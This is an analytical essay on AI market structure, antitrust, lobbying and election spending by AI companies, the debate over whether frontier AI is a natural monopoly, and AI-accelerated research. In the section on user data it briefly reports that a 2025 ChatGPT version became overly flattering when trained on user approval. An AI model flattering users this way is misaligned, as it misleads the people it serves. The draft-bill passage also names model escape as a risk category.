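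Britain's competition authority is examining how Microsoft's existing position affects competition in AI, according to the National Law Review. The Review notes that integration can be a large advantage even without exclusionary conduct. Integration can also benefit customers, because an assistant that already has access to a company's documents and calendars takes less work to set up, and the company has one fewer supplier to check for security.

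Two dominant firms, Apple and Google, have agreed to use Google's Gemini models in Apple's Siri assistant. Google's technology gains a route to more than 2.5 billion active Apple devices, and Apple gets a capable model without having to build one. The agreement doesn't by itself prevent people from installing another assistant. Its effect on rivals will depend on whether their assistants can do the same things as Siri on the phone, such as reading messages or opening other apps.

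The most direct conflict has been over messaging. In October 2025 Meta changed WhatsApp's terms for businesses to keep out general-purpose chatbots, while its own assistant stayed in the app. According to PYMNTS, the European Commission warned that this "risks blocking competitors" from a fast-growing market. Meta said that WhatsApp's business service existed to help companies talk to their customers and that chatbots put a strain on it. Such a strain could justify charging chatbot companies for their traffic or limiting it, but it is a weaker reason to exclude them entirely.

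## How market power turns into political influence

In Salop and Scheffman's example, a dominant firm raised its rivals' costs by persuading the government to adopt a product standard. Such a rule is valuable to the firm because newcomers have to obey the law, while they can undercut a high price or find a way around an exclusive contract. Economists use the term regulatory capture for regulation that serves the regulated firms instead of the public.

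### Money, motive and small numbers

Competition leaves a firm in a very competitive market little profit to spend on politics. The firm also has little reason to spend, because it is small and most of the benefit would go to others, as ProMarket, a website of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, explains. A dominant firm has the money to spend on politics and a reason to do so, because it has profits to protect.

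The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups find it easier to act together than large ones. Suppose a tax on imports would be worth 100 million dollars to an industry, and the campaign to get it would cost 5 million. In an industry of 100 equal firms, each would gain 1 million, so none would pay for the campaign alone and each would hope the others did. In an industry of four equal firms, each would gain 25 million and would pay for the whole campaign if it had to. If the tax cost 50 million households 3 dollars each, they would lose 150 million in total, more than the industry gained, but hardly any of them would write to a politician about so small a loss.

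In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit and give politicians votes and money in return. Many economists had assumed that governments regulate to correct market failures. Stigler thought that an established industry would often prefer limits on entry to a cash subsidy, because a subsidy attracts new competitors who take a share of it. One of his examples was the American airline regulator, which had not allowed a new major airline since 1938.

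Politicians also lose votes when prices rise, so later versions of the theory predict that an industry will get only part of what it wants. *Delegation and Lobbying* (2025) notes that this approach explains why agencies give in to organised interests but explains little about how those interests persuade them. The airlines became a counterexample in 1978, when Congress opened the industry to new competitors even though most of the large airlines had opposed it.

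### The Medici circle

In *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm*, Zingales (2017) describes a "Medici vicious circle", named after the family that ruled Florence, in which firms use money to get political power and then use that power to make more money. One of his examples is the East India Company, which received a 15-year monopoly on English trade with Asia in 1600. It lobbied, paid bribes and lent the Treasury £3.2 million, and kept parts of the monopoly for 233 years.

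Zingales argues that a firm's need for political power grows with its ability to get it. A monopolist has more to lose if voters turn against it, especially if it owes its position to being first rather than to special skill, because a government could take such a firm's profits without much harm to production.

In *Market Competition and Political Influence*, Callander, Foarta and Sugaya (2022) model a similar loop mathematically. A policymaker can favour one firm over its competitors. Protection strengthens the market leader, and a stronger leader has more political influence, but only up to a point. A leader that no rival threatens has little reason to pay for protection, so its interests and the policymaker's begin to diverge. The policymaker may then want to keep some rivals in business. In the model, this can make the market even less efficient, because a policymaker who benefits from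 the leader's fear of competition has no reason to let a rival win.

### Do mergers increase lobbying?

The best evidence on the first half of the circle comes from Cowgill, Prat and Valletti (2024), in *Political Power and Market Power*. They begin with a model in which two firms sell the same product, which costs 1 a unit to make. If buyers will pay 11 minus the total quantity on sale, and a favourable rule adds R to that price, the firms' combined profit is

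2 × (10 + R)² / 9

and if they merge into a monopoly it becomes

(10 + R)² / 4

Suppose the regulator would prefer no such rule and wants R²/2 in political support to adopt it. The two separate firms gain from a stronger rule until R reaches 8, which requires 32 in support. The monopolist gains until R reaches 10 and provides 50. Rivals compete away part of what they gain from a favourable rule, and a merger lets them keep it. This assumes that both firms want the same rule. If one had been lobbying for it and the other against it, their merger could reduce lobbying.

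To test the prediction, Cowgill and colleagues followed more than 15,000 American companies, nearly all of them publicly traded, from 1999 to 2017. They combined the earlier spending of companies that later merged, so that a merged firm would not seem to have increased its spending just because it was larger than either company alone. They also controlled for revenue and for trends in each industry. After an average merger, the combined firm spent about $140,000 a year more on lobbying than the separate companies had in total.

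Companies choose when to merge, and whatever prompts a merger might also prompt lobbying. Cowgill and colleagues made a second estimate based on merger waves, the periods when many companies in an industry merge at once. A company that earned most of its revenue in an industry going through a wave was more likely to merge, for reasons that had little to do with its own politics. Using this method, they estimated the increase at about $300,000 a year. But merger waves often follow new technology or regulation, either of which could increase lobbying without any merger.

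Their two methods together imply that merging firms increased their lobbying by roughly 15 to 35 per cent. The effect was larger for big companies and for mergers within one industry, as the theory predicts. Trade associations also spent more after mergers in their industries. Donations through companies' political action committees, which collect money from staff and shareholders for candidates, rose by only $8,000 to $20,000 a year, and in some estimates this rise could have been due to chance.

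Companies had not increased their lobbying in the six months before a merger, so they don't seem to have been lobbying mainly to get it approved. An earlier study by Nolan McCarty and Sepehr Shahshahani, which compared whole industries, found no strong link between concentration and lobbying. The merger study is more convincing because it followed the same companies over time. But Cowgill and colleagues did not examine which rules the extra lobbying targeted or whether any of them changed, and they point out that some rules an industry supports, such as safety standards, may also be good for consumers.

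### Small sums and large stakes

If firms can buy favourable laws, they pay surprisingly little for them. Google spent about $16 million on lobbying in 2014, around 0.02 per cent of its revenue. In 2003, Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder asked why there was so little money in American politics, since companies should have been giving far more if donations bought policies worth billions. They reviewed about 40 studies of votes in Congress and found that in three out of four cases donations had no detectable effect or seemed to backfire. Most campaign money came from individuals, who appeared to give because they liked taking part in politics.

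Zingales replies that companies may not need to spend much, because the public is so badly organised. He recommends judging their power by what they get, and gives the example of Congress extending copyright whenever Disney's rights to Mickey Mouse were about to run out. But Congress did not extend it again, and the first Mickey Mouse films went out of copyright in 2024. His argument is also hard to test, because spending can't count against it if high spending is a sign of power and low spending is a sign of even greater power.

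Companies can spend small sums on lobbying, have little effect on any one decision, and still earn a good return. In a study of American energy policy, the economist Karam Kang (2016) estimated that lobbying changed a proposal's chance of becoming law only very slightly but returned more than twice its cost on average. If a law is worth $1 billion to a company, raising the law's chance of passing by a fifth of a percentage point is worth $2 million.

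Companies also lobby against one another, and much of that spending cancels out. Little lobbying may therefore be a worse sign than heavy lobbying, if the reason is that the leading firm has bought its main opponent. Large firms also lose political fights. Congress banned corporate donations to federal candidates in 1907 and strengthened competition law in 1914, and the New Deal broke up banking and utility groups. *David and Goliath* (2019) found that industry had far greater lobbying resources than civil society groups on privacy in the European Union, yet the EU had adopted one of the world's strictest data protection laws in 2016. Such defeats show that the circle of market power and political influence can be broken, although Zingales counts four decades of reform in the American case.

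### Jobs, expertise and research

Much political influence never appears in lobbying accounts. *The Polarization Effect of Monopsonistic Lobbying* (2025) draws on the idea of lobbying as a "legislative subsidy", in which a company's lobbyists give politicians free research and drafting. This mostly helps politicians who already agree with the company, so it can change which laws they work on without changing their views.

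A company can also offer regulators a career, and the offer is more credible from a firm that is expected to be around in ten years. Zingales's example is Robert Rubin, who as Treasury secretary supported a change in the law that would let Citigroup keep its insurance business. Rubin left the Treasury in July 1999, after the House of Representatives had passed its version, and took a $15 million-a-year job at Citigroup in October. The timing doesn't show that the prospect of a job affected his judgment, and the change had broad support in the House, which passed it by 343 to 86.

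Access is similarly hard to interpret. Google employees and associates visited the White House 427 times between January 2009 and October 2015. During that period, the Federal Trade Commission decided not to bring a case against Google that some of its staff had wanted. But the commission's economists had advised against suing, and the Justice Department later sued Google over search and won.

Regulators often depend on companies for facts. DuPont delayed liability for polluting the water near a West Virginia factory for more than 30 years by hiding what it knew, according to research that Zingales cites. Companies can shape outside research too. In the 1960s the American sugar industry paid Harvard scientists for a review that played down sugar's part in heart disease, and readers didn't learn who had paid for it. AI policy faces the same problem, because a few companies employ many of the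 people who know how frontier models work and also fund a lot of university research. These ties are evidence of dependence, but showing that the money had altered a finding would take evidence like the sugar industry's letters, which historians found decades later.

In 2024, Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts in AI policy about how companies might capture it. Fifteen mentioned influence over which issues governments discuss, 13 mentioned direct advocacy, and 10 mentioned influence over academics. The experts worried mainly about weak regulation or none. The interviews are a useful guide to where to look for capture, but they don't measure how often it happens.

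### AI companies in Washington

Nvidia reported $2.15 million of federal lobbying for July to September 2026, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, each a company record, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). The headline total of $7.5 million is higher than the sum of the filings because the companies use different accounting methods. Nvidia's spending has grown the fastest, from $640,000 in all of 2024 to about $6 million in the first nine months of 2026, though that is still only about a millionth of its market value.

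Older technology companies spend as much or more on lobbying. Google regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (2026). Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI together employed 307 lobbyists in early 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress (Fortune, 2026).

The filings list topics such as export controls, child safety, the electricity costs of data centres and, in OpenAI's case, protection from antitrust law when competitors share information. They don't show what a company asked for. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) adds that declared spending alone can't show that a decision changed.

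Some decisions have gone the industry's way. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* reports that Meta, OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed state AI laws, and that President Trump issued an executive order to limit those laws in December 2025. But the president had his own reasons for the order, and the industry had already failed to get a ban on state AI rules through Congress, where the Senate rejected it 99 to 1. Record lobbying also didn't stop the government from forcing Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June 2026.

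A case from Europe is stronger evidence than spending totals because it links a specific request to a legislative text. In 2023 *Time* magazine published a document in which OpenAI had asked EU officials not to treat general-purpose AI systems as "high risk" under the planned AI Act. The version that the European Parliament approved did not treat them that way, and it included some wording close to what OpenAI had suggested. But Google and Microsoft had made similar requests, and legislators may have found the argument persuasive on its merits.

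### The 2026 midterm elections

AI money also went into last month's elections for Congress, mostly through super PACs. These committees can spend unlimited amounts on campaigns but can't give money to candidates. Leading the Future, which wants light national regulation, raised $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First Action, which wants stricter oversight, raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026).

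In the days after the election, NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reported wins for 41 of the 48 candidates backed by Leading the Future and 10 of the 17 backed by Public First. These figures are weak evidence of influence, because many of Leading the Future's candidates were running in safe seats and would have won without help.

The clearest contest was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI law, and Public First spent $15 million in support. Bores lost despite the larger spending in support. The result may still have frightened other politicians away from the subject, an effect that counting wins would miss. The winning side also lost a further $25 million donation, which Brockman cancelled because OpenAI employees objected so strongly.

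As the public became more hostile to AI, both networks largely avoided the general election. Only 5 per cent of their direct spending went to closely fought general-election races, according to an analysis by The Intercept described in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). Backing a winning candidate didn't guarantee that candidate's support on AI policy. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida and came out in favour of state AI rules that its donors oppose.

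The money may matter more when Congress starts writing laws. A bill has to pass both houses, and most bills need 60 of 100 votes in the Senate, so blocking regulation takes the support of far fewer legislators than passing it.

### The bill that Anthropic circulated

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a draft AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. It would require developers of frontier models to test them, publish safety information, report serious incidents and submit to independent evaluators. The Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to halt a model that posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. No other federal agency could halt a model on its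 own authority, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. The bill would also override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports.

Critics of Anthropic's draft AI safety bill objected to its high threshold for intervention, to the loss of state powers, and to letting companies choose and pay their own evaluators. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which is already before the House. Bullock thought its main weaknesses were the limits on the government's power to write detailed rules and to shut down models in an emergency, but added that there could be a good reason for both limits, since a president might abuse these powers against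 a disliked company. The blogger thezvi was much harsher in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, accusing Anthropic of putting its business interests ahead of safety.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied two days after the leak, and thezvi quotes his reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said that the draft turned ideas the company had publicly promoted for months into legal language, and that its risk threshold came from California law. He said courts should have to approve a shutdown because the power was open to abuse, but the standard of proof should not be too high for the power ever to be used. He also pointed out that a court could halt a model's use inside the company as well as its release. He said Anthropic would rewrite the section on state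 laws, reconsider the threshold and look for ways to stop companies from shopping around for lenient evaluators.

A company that drafts the rules for its own industry is doing what capture theory predicts, and a rich company could afford regular evaluations more easily than a new rival could. According to *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026), David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, complained that the bill could cover much of Silicon Valley and hurt start-ups. But the bill would also put duties on Anthropic that federal law doesn't impose today, and many others in the industry want less regulation than it contains.

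Scott Wiener, a California state senator who was then running for Congress and has since won, was one of the critics. Public First, which Anthropic helps to fund, had given $3 million to a committee supporting him, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. He still said that Anthropic's bill did too little to protect the public.

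## Whether frontier AI tends towards monopoly

OpenAI's president and Anthropic paid for opposing campaigns in last month's elections. If one company came to dominate frontier AI, it would no longer face a rival of its own size in politics or in the market. Some economists and lawyers think the cost of building AI could lead to this even if no company tries to exclude another.

### How costs can produce a monopoly

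A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two or more can. If C(Q) is the cost of producing a quantity Q, this means that

C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

however two firms divide the output. Water supply is a familiar example. A second network of pipes would cost about as much as the first, and each would carry half the water.

Suppose a frontier model costs $5 billion to train and $1 to run for each hour of an agent's work. One firm that sells 10 billion hours spends $15 billion, or $1.50 an hour. If two firms each train a model and sell 5 billion hours, each spends $10 billion, or $2 an hour.

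The difference shrinks as the market grows. At 100 billion units, one firm's average cost is $1.05 and two firms' is $1.10. This is still technically a natural monopoly, since a second training run always adds some cost, but most customers would pay 5 cents more to have two suppliers competing for them.

Whether two firms can both survive is a separate question. If their models are identical, competition pushes the price down to $1 and neither recovers its $5 billion. If the models differ enough for each firm to charge $2, sales of 10 billion units bring in $10 billion more than running costs, which pays for two models. In general, the market has room for about

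number of firms = (price − running cost) × units sold / fixed cost

At 100 billion units there would be room for 20 firms if training still cost $5 billion, but it might cost more in a bigger market. The economist John Sutton argued in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) that where firms win customers by spending more on quality, a bigger market can lead them to spend more instead of making room for more firms. If sales grew tenfold and developers responded by training $50 billion models, there would still be room for only two firms.

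### The case for concentration

Korinek and Vipra's *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024, final version 2025) makes the main economic case for worrying about monopoly. Training is the large fixed cost, while adapting a trained model to a particular trade costs much less and running it costs less still. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on computing for frontier models had roughly tripled every year for 15 years. If that continued, a single model could cost a trillion dollars by the end of the decade, and a market of a given size would support fewer and fewer developers. They add that the market is also growing, and that nobody knows whether it will grow faster than training costs.

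Developers also benefit from economies of scope, which are savings from making several products together. The same model can check computer code, plan a holiday and give health advice, so its developer spreads one training bill over all three. A rival that wants to offer only health advice still needs most of the same general training. In an earlier version, *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), the same two economists expected these savings to leave only a few developers of the most advanced models.

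Chips, data and skilled people are all scarce. The bank Wells Fargo estimated in early 2024 that Nvidia had 98 per cent of the market for data-centre graphics processors, the chips that most AI runs on. Google and Meta can train on what people post to YouTube and Instagram, while 79 per cent of American news sites blocked the program OpenAI uses to collect text. Researchers prefer to work where the chips are, so a newcomer has to pay them extra to move.

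Korinek and Vipra put less weight on the feedback loop in which a popular model collects more user data, improves and becomes more popular. They note that user data isn't the main source of better models, and cite the economist Joshua Gans, who showed that if the value of extra data falls quickly enough, the trailing firm gains more from each addition. They see a more distinctive danger in AI that helps to build better AI. Vertical integration, in which one company owns several stages of production, is another concern, because a company with its own chips, cloud or office software could deny them to rival developers. But it could also lower prices, since one company adds a single markup where two would each add their own.

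When the 2023 version of Korinek and Vipra's paper came out, OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear lead over every other model. By November 2024, 16 developers had passed the original GPT-4, and Korinek and Vipra described the competition as fierce. Their argument about monopoly concerns how the market might develop.

### Goldstein and Salib's reply

In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that the market for general-purpose models will probably stay competitive. They leave aside chips, cloud computing and vertical integration.

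They first compare fixed costs with demand. GPT-4 cost roughly $100 million to train and GPT-5 perhaps $1 billion. OpenAI expected more than $13 billion of revenue in 2025, and they estimate its running costs at around $5 billion. A $1 billion training cost doesn't look like much of a barrier in a market of that size.

But this counts only a single training run, and a developer also pays for experiments, failed runs and work on the next model. Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI*, a report by an investor in Anthropic, estimates that businesses now spend $177 billion a year on AI, and that AI earns $1.70 for every dollar spent on developing models. Development therefore costs about $104 billion, or 59 per cent of revenue, excluding the cost of running models. Much of that spending goes on competing with rivals, and a monopolist could spend less. The figures are still closer to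 Sutton's account, in which spending grows with the market, than to one in which fixed costs become trivial.

Their next argument concerns fast followers, developers that match the leader a few months later for much less money. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, which was far better than GPT-4 and cost just over $5 million to train. Goldstein and Salib give two reasons to expect more fast followers. First, the cost of training a model of a given ability halves about every eight months, so a $5 billion model would cost about $625 million to match two years later. They say the railways would not have been much of a natural monopoly either if the cost of laying track had fallen that fast. Second, ability rises slowly with computing. If ten times as much computing cuts a model's errors by a tenth, a follower with a tenth of the leader's computing makes only 11 per cent more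 errors.

The $5 million figure covers only the final training run. *A "Minority Report" on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem* (Barnett 2026) cites estimates of around $500 million once development and infrastructure are included. Goldstein and Salib reply that the figure for GPT-4 leaves out the same sort of costs, and that anyone can now repeat DeepSeek's method cheaply. They are right that copying V3 itself is cheap, but a company that wants to stay six months behind a moving frontier has to keep paying for staff and chips.

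Goldstein and Salib also deny that user data gives the leader much of an advantage. They argue that since late 2024, developers have improved models mainly through reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a problem whose answer a computer can check, such as a maths problem, and training strengthens whatever led to the correct answers. Progress depends on having enough good problems and enough training environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model can practise. Engineers can build both before the product has any users. Goldstein and Salib add that training too much on users' approval can make a model worse, as OpenAI found in 2025 when a version of ChatGPT became too flattering. They concede that user data could matter again for work that is hard to simulate, such as an electrician's.

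*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion with a mathematical model. In the model, the market tips towards natural monopoly when use improves an AI system fast enough relative to how quickly data go out of date. The paper places today's training methods, including learning from human feedback and from AI-generated data, on the monopoly side of that threshold. This is hard to accept for AI-generated data, because a developer can produce it without any customers. But Goldstein and Salib's argument has a weakness too. Replacing user data with training environments weakens the feedback from users, but it also adds to fixed costs, because environments are expensive to build and a developer pays for them once, however many customers it has.

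They argue that product differences help several developers survive by keeping prices above running costs. Some people prefer Claude's manner, others find ChatGPT better at mathematics, and some will pay for both. These differences also give each developer some market power.

Finally, Goldstein and Salib argue that some market power is useful. They rely on Aghion and Howitt's theory that companies innovate in the hope of temporary monopoly profits. They say about four companies at the frontier earn extra profits for a few months, until followers compete those profits away and the leaders have to innovate again. They think this may be close to ideal. They particularly oppose treating AI as a utility, with one protected supplier and regulated prices, because even experts disagree about which research will work, and the only way to find out is to make a variety of expensive bets. If a natural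 monopoly did appear, they would advise doing nothing, at least for now.

That advice fits a contested market much better than a lasting monopoly. If followers stopped catching up, progress could slow, as it does in Aghion and Howitt's model when a leader can block its successors. Goldstein and Salib's defence of market power therefore depends on their claim about fast followers.

Four of the premises in this dispute are empirical: how large development costs are compared with sales, how far other developers are behind the leading ones, how much user data improves a model, and how much more customers will pay for the best model. The first and last are the easiest to check against market data.

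### Chips and cloud computing

The lower layers of the industry are the most concentrated. The OECD's 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence markets* puts Nvidia's share of the market for graphics processors at 90 per cent in 2023, and the combined share of the three largest cloud companies at 74 per cent. Both figures are old, and Amazon and Google now design their own AI chips. OpenAI agreed in 2025 to use Google's. But Amazon and Google are also two of the largest cloud companies, so developers who use these chips to reduce their dependence on Nvidia may come to depend more on their cloud supplier.

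Few newcomers could match what the largest technology companies spend. The five largest American ones invested $400 billion in 2025, and forecasts for 2026 reach $660 billion. The OECD warns that companies with their own infrastructure may also cope with rising energy costs and shortages better than smaller rivals can.

### Models

Competition among models looks much healthier. According to the OECD, the number of companies developing language models rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026, and quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80 per cent. The OECD also tracks an "economic frontier", the models that offer the best performance for their price. Three years ago, two developers reached it. Eight do now, and a model usually stays there for only a few months. Lower prices don't always make a job cheaper, because developers charge by the token, a short piece of text that a model reads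 or writes, and an agent can use far more tokens than a chatbot.

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studied actual use of AI models, mostly on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can choose among hundreds of them. The price of matching the best models of 2023 had fallen about a thousandfold. The most-used model typically lost first place within a few months, and Anthropic, Google and xAI each led at some point in 2025. None of the ten most popular models in December 2025 had existed ten months earlier. Turnover is probably slower elsewhere, because OpenRouter's customers are disproportionately start-ups and the service is designed to make switching easy. On Microsoft's cloud, most firms that used several models still gave more than 90 per cent of their work to one.

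Some of Demirer and colleagues' other results suggest market power. When a supplier changed a model's price, use of that model from that supplier changed by only a slightly larger percentage. By Lerner's formula, an elasticity of 1.1 would imply an extraordinarily high index of 0.91. But the estimate comes from day-to-day price changes, and customers may take several months to rewrite their software. One would also expect a high index for a product with large fixed costs.

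Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the main test of the argument about fast followers. Goldstein and Salib put them about six months behind the frontier. Demirer and colleagues found that they cost about 90 per cent less than closed models with similar test scores, yet accounted for less than 30 per cent of use on OpenRouter. Menlo Ventures reports that open-weight models now account for 19 per cent of businesses' use, up from 11 per cent a year earlier, but only 4 per cent of spending. On those figures, businesses pay more than five times as much for each unit of use of a closed model. They may be paying some of that premium for reliability, security and support, but cheaper followers have not stopped the leaders from charging much more.

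Entry is also much easier behind the frontier than at it. xAI reached third place in one ranking within 17 months of its founding in 2023, but it had Elon Musk's money. The number of companies offering closed models on OpenRouter stayed at 10 from April to December 2025. The total number of developers there, including those with open models, nearly doubled to 85 over the whole year.

### Who leads

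Estimates of market share differ on which developer leads, partly because they measure different things. The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI, but Anthropic is gaining fast* reports a survey of 100 large companies by Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI. The payments company Ramp counts how many of its mostly American business customers pay each developer, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time*. TechRadar's *Anthropic becomes the 'Apple of AI' as it grabs most revenue* describes figures Vercel publishes on spending through its service, which passes requests to different models. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reports which platform 162 companies mainly use to build and coordinate agents.

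| Source of figures | Date | What it measures | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen Horowitz | January 2026 | Spending on models by 100 large companies | – | 56% | – |
| Ramp | April 2026 | Companies that pay each developer | 34.4% | 32.3% | – |
| Vercel | July 2026 | Spending through its service | 65.1% | – | – |
| Marshall | August 2026 | Main platform for agents | 11% | 33% | 24% |
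| Menlo Ventures | November 2026 | Businesses' spending on models through direct software connections | 55% | 31% | 9% |

Menlo Ventures and Andreessen Horowitz each found that the company they had invested in was ahead, although their surveys were ten months apart. All the spending figures nevertheless show a concentrated market. Menlo Ventures' shares give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of at least 4,067, more than twice the level that the US Department of Justice calls highly concentrated. The previous year's shares, 40 per cent for Anthropic, 27 for OpenAI and 21 for Google, give at least 2,770.

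Anthropic's prices also look like those of a firm with some market power. It received 65.1 per cent of the spending through Vercel for 30 per cent of the tokens, so its customers paid about 4.4 times as much per token as other developers' customers did. But 81 per cent of the companies in Andreessen Horowitz's survey used three or more families of models, so many of them already had an alternative. The share figures are not enough to show whether the high prices come from market power or from a better product, which rivals may overtake within months.

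### Applications

An application puts a model to a particular use, such as writing software or answering customers' questions. Barnett lists dozens of suppliers. There are so many because starting an application takes much less money than training a model. Established software companies also do well, with 91 per cent of the market for AI tools in IT departments and 68 per cent in human resources, according to Menlo Ventures.

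Developers of frontier models are moving into this layer too. Sales of their own coding agents grew from $1 billion to $24 billion in a year. Sales of other companies' coding products nearly tripled, to $10 billion, but the model developers' share of the market rose from under a quarter to about 70 per cent. Many independent coding companies now have to buy models from their largest competitors. A model developer could disadvantage them by charging them more or by giving its own product the newest model first. But it also earns money from every independent company that uses its model, which is a reason to treat them well.

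Consumer chatbots are more concentrated still. ChatGPT had about 75 per cent of American use in December 2025, according to figures that Barnett cites.

### Partnerships with cloud companies

Most AI start-ups cannot afford the computing they need, so they have made deals with cloud companies. Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019 and committed about $13 billion in all. In return it got access to OpenAI's technology, a share of any profits and, at first, the exclusive right to supply OpenAI with cloud computing. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic.

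Regulators worried that a few large companies would use such deals to control the new market. In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to supply information about their partnerships. British and European authorities also opened inquiries. A cloud company that supplies a developer and also builds competing models has a conflict of interest. Korinek and Vipra warned that Microsoft, by then working on its own models, could use its position as OpenAI's only cloud supplier to "strangle" it. Developers can also use investment deals to restrict competition. In October 2024, OpenAI insisted that its new investors, including Nvidia, not put money into its rivals.

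Barnett thinks regulators have misread the partnerships between AI start-ups and large technology companies, which he considers a sensible division of labour. OpenAI was good at research, and Microsoft had money and data centres. Ordinary venture capitalists might not have risked billions on a company with large losses and no proven business. Without Microsoft, he argues, OpenAI might still be little known and Google would have one less serious rival. He thinks regulators who object need to show how a start-up could have reached the market as quickly without such a partner. If they block the partnerships, he argues, only the large technology companies may be able to afford to develop frontier models.

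He also shows that the most famous deal, between Microsoft and OpenAI, became less exclusive. In January 2025 Microsoft exchanged its exclusive right for a right of first refusal, so OpenAI had to offer it new cloud work before going elsewhere. OpenAI signed contracts with Google and the cloud company CoreWeave that June, and Microsoft's right of first refusal ended in October.

This is good evidence that Microsoft did not control OpenAI, but weaker evidence about partnerships in general, because OpenAI renegotiated after ChatGPT had made it one of the most sought-after customers in the world. A small developer with one cloud supplier would have much less bargaining power. Barnett's argument about finance also applies less to the leading developers now that Anthropic has sold shares to the public. A partnership that helped a start-up enter the market in 2019 could still hold back a newer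 start-up today, for instance if the cloud company gave its established partner priority for scarce chips.

### AI that helps to build better AI

Korinek and Vipra worry most about a feedback loop to which past monopolies offer little guide. If one developer's internal models are better than its rivals', it can use them to build the next version faster, and that version speeds up its research again. They add that this depends on further progress not becoming harder too quickly.

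The loop can widen the leader's advantage in ability, but it does not by itself lengthen a lead measured in months. If each developer's speed depends only on how good its own AI is, the follower passes through the same stages as the leader, at the same speeds, and stays equally far behind in time. Suppose the leader scores 100 on some test and a follower six months behind scores 90. If better AI now triples the leader's pace, six months later the leader scores 130 and the follower scores 100. The lead is still six months, but it has grown from 10 points to 30, and customers may pay far more for a 30-point advantage.

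The lead will grow in months as well only if the leader has some further advantage, such as higher revenue to spend on chips. Followers can shorten the lead by hiring the leader's staff, copying its methods or renting its models. They can rent only the models the leader releases, so a developer that kept its best models for its own researchers would be harder to catch.

AI developers' use of AI in their own work has grown very quickly. In late 2024 Google announced that AI generated more than a quarter of its new code. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the code contributed at the company the month before. Writing code is only one part of research. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated from its own models' ratings that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work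 in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

These percentages don't translate directly into speed. If writing code takes 40 per cent of a project's time and AI reduces that to nothing, the project still takes 60 per cent as long as before, so research goes about 1.7 times as fast. After that, progress may depend mainly on how many experiments the available chips can run. Heavy use of AI at one company also doesn't show that its lead is compounding, because rivals may be speeding up just as much.

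Following several generations of models would provide better evidence. If a lead compounds, the gap in ability between the leader and the next developer should grow even when the two have similar amounts of computing. Computing needs to be similar because a company could also widen its lead by buying more chips. The leader should also keep first place for longer, and be able to raise its prices without losing customers. The rapid turnover that Demirer and colleagues found in 2025 counts against compounding up to then. Anthropic's rise from 40 to 55 per cent of business spending over the following year is consistent with compounding, but one good series of products could also explain it, and OpenAI's share grew in the same period.

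Public rankings could miss the most important change, a widening lead in unreleased models. If the leading developer delayed its releases, rivals would appear to be catching up while its internal models pulled further ahead. An outside evaluator could check for this by testing each developer's best internal model on the same tasks on the same day, and repeating the comparison every few months.

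## How control of AI could become lasting economic and political power

Some researchers fear that if a developer's internal models pulled far ahead of its rivals', the company, or a government that controlled it, could go beyond raising prices and end up making most of the important decisions for everyone else. Power is still far more spread out than that. No country earns more than about a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much as 1 per cent, according to *Extreme power concentration*, Rose Hadshar's profile for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours.

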